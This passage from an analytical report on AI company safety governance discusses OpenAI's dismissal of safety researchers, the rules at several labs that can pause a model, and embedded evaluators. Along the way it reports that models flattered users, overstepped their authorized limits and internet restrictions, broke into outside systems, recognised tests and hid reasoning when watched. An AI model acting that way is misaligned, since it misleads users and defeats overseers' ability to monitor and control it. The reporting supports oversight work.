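Some of these statements are compatible. OpenAI may have authorized Korbak to talk to METR, but not on Signal. The disagreement over Wang's email is easier to settle, because the company's logs should show whether she opened that inbox once or many times.

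### The open letter, Congress and California

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had talked with board members and top executives about their dealings with outsiders. They also denied being the source of The Information's article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere.

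OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. In a memo the company shared with NPR, a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." None of the three bodies is known to have replied publicly in its own name. That matters because management made the decision the letter disputes, and the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, could look into it separately.

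The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not ended that work when the Journal published its report later that month. The company said at that time that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. They asked what the three had shared, with whom and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by November 13. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers", which goes further than the present evidence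 supports, since the three say they mainly argued for a policy inside the company and did their assigned work with METR. OpenAI has not published answers that would settle the dispute.

California was already investigating the Hugging Face attack. It served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, two days before the dismissals, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena cannot have started the leak investigation, because the security team had questioned the researchers about a week before it dismissed them.

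In the lawsuit that followed in November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI had been open about the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit is about the danger to the public, so it may never establish why the three researchers lost their jobs.

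### Why a company can enforce secrecy more strictly than safety

Casar and his colleagues also cited an earlier warning reported by The New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. By contrast, when the company suspected a leak, it opened an investigation within weeks, inspected personal phones and dismissed three people about a week later. If the Times report is accurate, OpenAI put far more effort into enforcing its confidentiality rules than into acting on that warning.

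A company can enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly than its safety commitments without being cynical. It can dismiss an employee who breaks a confidentiality rule. When the company itself breaks a safety commitment, the employees who notice are usually junior to the executives responsible. OpenAI's security team could summon Balesni and ask for his phone, but Leike had no power to summon the executives who allocated processors and ask to see their records.

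A breach of confidentiality is also easier to identify. An employee either used an unapproved app on a given day or didn't. OpenAI could fall behind on the 20 percent for months and still say it would catch up by 2027. The commitment to keep models monitorable has the same weakness, because a model whose reasoning is somewhat harder to read than the last one's doesn't obviously breach it.

The harm also falls on different companies. OpenAI may lose money within the year if a competitor learns how Astra works. Poor monitoring of OpenAI's tests may cause no harm, and when it does, the victim may be another company, as Hugging Face was.

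Strict secrecy makes the safety commitment harder to enforce. An employee who wants to prove that her team did not get the computing power it was promised needs internal figures, which are confidential. This is probably why the people who told Fortune about the Superalignment team did so anonymously. Their anonymity made it easier for OpenAI to dispute what the promise had meant.

Still, there are good reasons to guard a model's design, some of them about safety. Pachocki worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and a leaked method for building one could speed up that race. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees, but it also tells employees not to share model architectures with METR. OpenAI's strictness about designs, on its own, is therefore not evidence of bad faith.

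The phrase "working norms of the time" suggests a narrower problem. If employees routinely used Signal with outside researchers and managers knew about it, OpenAI's confidentiality policy was decoupled from daily practice. A company that starts to enforce a neglected rule can surprise honest employees, as the new principal surprised the teachers in Hallett's study. If most employees break the rule, managers have a reason to dismiss almost any of them and can choose whom to enforce it against, as Google could with the two-week deadline it cited against Gebru.

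### A justified dismissal or a pretext

All three were outspoken about safety, but this alone does not establish retaliation. Korbak and Balesni were in touch with outside researchers partly because of their safety work, so investigators honestly looking for a leak to an outside safety researcher would also have examined them early. The timing is also consistent with an honest search, because the investigation followed a news report about Astra, not Balesni's proposal in August. But a company looking for an excuse could have used the same report.

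OpenAI's silence about details is a little more telling. Privacy is a good reason not to discuss former employees' misconduct in public, but it does not explain withholding the details from the employees themselves, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly. Perhaps its lawyers did not want to create documents that could be used in a lawsuit. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI now refers to a "pattern of misconduct", which is a more serious charge than using the wrong app but no easier to check.

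The facts are harder to establish because the messages disappeared. They might have shown that Balesni and Korbak leaked secrets or that they were careful not to. Korbak reasonably calls the disappearing-message setting a basic precaution in Silicon Valley. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had used a form of disappearing email to send directors his case against Altman because he was afraid it would leak. But an employer investigating a real leak would have reason to distrust an employee who had deleted her conversations with the main suspect.

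The best evidence would be a comparison with how OpenAI treated other employees. Its investigators questioned people besides these three. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more plausible. OpenAI's account would be much more plausible if it had dismissed an engineer with no interest in safety policy for the same conduct. Only the company has the records to make this comparison.

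OpenAI may also have found real but minor violations and dismissed employees it would have let off with a warning if they had been less troublesome. What the three have said publicly is consistent with this, since Korbak admits using Signal, which OpenAI says was not approved. But OpenAI has not publicly shown why the violations deserved dismissal.

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Because OpenAI has not explained what the three did wrong, a cautious employee may avoid outside evaluators altogether, even when talking to them is part of her job. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three by publishing the rules Korbak has asked for on how staff may deal with auditors, including which topics and apps are allowed and who can grant an exception.

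## When AI companies' safety rules delayed or stopped a model

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could argue for models that people can monitor, but they could not hold back a model. Only a few executives and directors at the leading AI developers can do that. In 2025 and 2026, these executives and directors withdrew one model update, delayed several models and shelved another, sometimes because of a written rule and sometimes because something had already gone wrong.

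### Who can hold back a model

The Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power over safety than any other staff member at Anthropic. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives the officer six duties, including approving decisions to develop or release a model, making sure that safety work has enough resources, receiving reports of breaches, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear.

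Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The company's experts write it, and colleagues criticize the draft. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for disagreements between them, so it is unclear whether the officer could block a release the chief executive wanted.

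According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in 2024. In April 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, still counted the chief science officer among the people who could veto a big advance in capabilities. Executives would find a co-founder much harder to ignore or dismiss than a newly hired compliance officer. But a chief science officer also helps build the models he has to judge. A similar overlap would probably disqualify someone from serving as a data protection officer in Europe.

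Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. The Trust elects some of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must both approve in advance if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

Anthropic lets any employee report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer (Anthropic, 2026). Reports can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets a summary every quarter. Staff can also ask informally whether something would break the policy, which should help an employee who is not yet sure enough to accuse anyone.

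Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group can only advise executives. OpenAI (2025) told governments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved, but the committee is not publicly known to have done so.

When California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticized the restructuring. If an executive argues against a delay because it would cost a billion dollars, the directors are therefore supposed to disregard that argument.

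Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal council reviews the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous level of capability. Google generally releases such a model only after the responsible council accepts a *safety case*, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough. The company publishes little about how the councils reach decisions or what they have turned down.

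The table rates these arrangements on the seven features that seem to give oversight staff leverage in other industries. The ratings are judgments based on what the companies have published.

| Feature | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group and board committee | Google DeepMind: safety councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | Strong: the policy lists the officer's duties | Partial: the group advises on safeguards for listed dangers | Partial: the councils act when a model nears a threshold |
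| Access to information | Strong: the officer sees the full Risk Reports, as do at least 200 employees | Partial: the group reviews test results; wider access not public | Not public |
| Stop authority | Partial: shared with the chief executive | Split: the group has none, the committee can delay a release | Partial: a council must accept the safety case before general release |
| Reporting line | Partial: the board and trust receive the decisions, but the officer is a senior executive | Split: the group advises executives, the committee belongs to the board | Not public |
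| Protection from dismissal | Partial: for staff who report breaches; the officer's own terms not public | Partial: a general policy against retaliation; members' terms not public | Not public |
| Budget | Partial: the officer checks that resources are sufficient; amounts not public | Not public | Not public |
| Outside body | Partial: California law, a yearly outside review and embedded evaluators | Partial: California law, the restructuring terms and a pilot with evaluators | Partial: California law |

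California's SB 53 may protect less of these policies than it seems to. Anthropic handles the law's specific requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the California law and a European code. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework also contains internal practices that go beyond the law. A promise that appears only in a voluntary document may be harder to enforce, so an employee who plans to report a violation would benefit from checking which document contains the rule.

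### A third line of defense

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, thinks they should adopt a structure that banks and other large firms already use, which he describes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The teams that build and release models would manage the risks of their own work, and a risk or compliance team would advise them and challenge their judgments. Internal auditors, who answer to the board instead of the chief executive, would check whether both are doing their jobs.

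In a later paper Schuett argued that such auditors could find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees how the company carries it out and receives complaints about breaches. Schuett would divide this work. An internal auditor would have no part in releases and could examine the officer's own decisions. The closest thing Anthropic has is a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewers do not judge the outcome, so a poor risk assessment could pass if it went through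 every required step.

Schuett's proposal draws on practice in other industries and has not been tested at an AI company. US banks that had to set up risk committees and appoint chief risk officers did not become measurably safer, so an AI company that only created an audit department might not either. Direct access to the board is probably the most important part of his plan.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

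On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users found that it now flattered them, praised bad ideas, and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to roll back the update three days later.

OpenAI explained in a post the following week that the update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, so the testers had only an impression, while data supported launching. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

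The testers had no rule to cite because the Preparedness Framework does not cover flattery. Responsible-AI staff are in much the same position when engineers ask them for an acceptable error rate and no law or policy sets one.

After users complained, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure the problem precisely and the trial results looked good. A tester with misgivings can cite that promise, but someone else still decides whether her misgivings count as a problem, and OpenAI did not give testers a veto.

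OpenAI gave up fairly little by withdrawing the update, since it still had the previous version and could restore it within days. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would keep its new promise if a delay meant losing customers to a competitor.

### A threshold that applied before release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

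In early August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, stayed on hold until August 28. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was tightening its controls after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI also started to rewrite its safety framework.

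OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on September 1 and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking.

The Critical level was useful because it applied before release. If the framework had covered only launches, safety staff who wanted to stop internal work in August could have argued only that stopping was prudent. But executives were also responding to an embarrassing incident and might have tightened security without any rule. OpenAI has not said who first argued for the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff persuaded the executives or the executives had already decided.

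Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, acknowledges in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the pause was expensive, but is more critical of what happened next. The safety testers found that, about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When they told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

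Doubt about a model's safety is not evidence that it is dangerous, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to trust its safeguards. The testers' problem was again partly the lack of a rule. The 2025 framework set thresholds for model capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it treated the possibility of a model deliberately underperforming in tests as a research subject and set no level at which OpenAI promised to stop.

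Rodriguez also objects to a 2025 clause that allows OpenAI to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set conditions, including that it publicly announce the change, and it is not known to have used the clause for Astra. Even without using the clause, an executive can point to it when an employee cites the framework and a less careful competitor is about to launch.

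### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

This seems the best example from these two years of a company's own tests stopping a public release. The decision also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, days before. The report does not establish which rule OpenAI applied or who invoked it.

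The company was already under pressure to be careful. It had just paused training and tool use for its most capable models because an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) had got around restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. The testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o in 2025 had no similar incident to cite. By September 2026, testers who found a model exceeding its limits could cite several incidents that had started that way, so executives probably found their results much harder to dismiss.

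### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's staff could cite a stronger promise than OpenAI's staff could, because Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. However, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately.

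Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, replaced that promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It therefore turned its strictest standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone. Another reason was the lack of federal agreement on regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

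Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay models it calls *highly capable*, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or have dramatically sped up AI progress. It will delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and it has not yet done the same.

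Suppose Anthropic's testers conclude that a highly capable model lacks adequate safeguards, and a competitor with even weaker ones plans to launch a similar model next month. Under the old policy, a tester could say that the company had promised not to go ahead. Under the new policy, neither condition for a delay applies, so she can only argue that going ahead would be unwise. An executive may answer that the competitor will create the danger anyway, but if the company relies on that answer, the board and the trust now have to approve the decision. The rewrite left staff without a rule to cite, but gave directors and trustees more say in some of the cases the rule used to cover.

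Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. thezvi replies that people made important decisions based on the old promises, so breaking them makes future promises less credible. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to choose between the pledge and a model. That credit seems deserved, since quietly ignoring the pledge would have left staff and outsiders relying on a rule the company no longer followed.

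Anthropic had changed its policy to suit its practice before. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. The reason is plausible and the delay did no obvious harm, but Anthropic responded to the lapse by changing its own rule, which the surgeons at Advent could not do with the accreditor's 80-hour limit.

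Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026. Not all of them were weaker, since one gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But frequent revision makes it harder for employees to know which promise applies when they need to rely on one.

### Pauses that no rule required

Anthropic still paused some work after dropping the pledge. At the end of August 2026, it reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses, too, followed incidents, which the company had disclosed a month earlier: its models had broken into other organizations' systems during misconfigured tests.

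By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security or safety incident had prompted the pause he announced on November 30. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company planned to use the time to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow instructions and human values. It may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

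Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers may matter more than the six-week pause. A company can make up for a short delay by working faster afterwards, but safety teams that were too small to examine every model will be larger for as long as the transferred staff stay.

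Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the start of training, so they cannot check whether a delay took place. It also gives a good reason to think that one did, which is that Anthropic had already told investors in its filing for a stock market listing on October 26 that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

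The cost is also hard to establish. Amodei described the delays as costly, and he had said in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the November announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic had also released new versions of its leading models three weeks earlier, so it still had something new to sell.

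Amodei announced one new rule along with the pause. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as either. Much research serves both exempt and restricted purposes, since a technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. An employee who wants to enforce the 14-day wait will therefore need someone other than the project's leader to classify the research, just as someone other than the production managers had to assess the tablets at Wittman Pharma.

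None of the public accounts attributes any of these pauses to a particular employee's complaint. This is only weak evidence that complaints had no effect, because a manager who fixes a problem after a private warning has no reason to announce it, and an executive who adopts a subordinate's argument may present it as their own.

### Evaluators with employees' access

Outsiders with access to a company's internal work can give its safety staff some help. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI developers give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these *embedded evaluators* would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered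 the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic committed to this and OpenAI said it would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

An embedded evaluator could help an employee who thinks her team has skipped a test. The evaluator can ask to see the results without risking a promotion. His employer does not depend on the launch, although it needs the company to keep giving him access.

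In an earlier investigation at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied how much the company's models were speeding up its own research. Their access extended to sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

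According to METR's summary, reproduced in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

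His second reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the risk that METR was investigating. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment on a very important question. A possible compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second group of evaluators, who could publicly agree or disagree with METR without revealing the evidence.

METR's findings also bear on one of Anthropic's thresholds. Under the July policy, a model counts as highly capable if AI progress reaches twice the rate the company would otherwise expect, the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI probably caused most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards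 Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

If Anthropic were found to have crossed the threshold and the public version of a Risk Report left out important evidence, the company would have to let at least one outside reviewer see nearly all of it and comment publicly. Crossing the threshold would probably not trigger the promise to delay, since Anthropic would struggle to show that OpenAI was far behind. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from November 19 that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If this was the automated research threshold, Cotra and the company agreed within two weeks of METR's report, which would be a good example of how outsiders and a written number can make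 a conclusion hard to avoid.

OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research began under less favorable conditions, after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI redacted some findings too. Access to files is much less useful if the people who could explain them are afraid to talk, and Korbak says some of his former colleagues at OpenAI now are.

Companies can end voluntary access, so some governments have become involved. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally binding, but Illinois's SB 315 requires audits by law, so a company cannot drop them when a competitor gets ahead.

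Whether audits help employees will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor can interview staff without their managers present, and whether the auditor may publish the findings. The researcher whose company relies on biological tests from March to launch a newer model would need to reach the auditor before the launch. An auditor who reads the company's records once a year could easily confirm that it tested a model in March without noticing that it released a different one.
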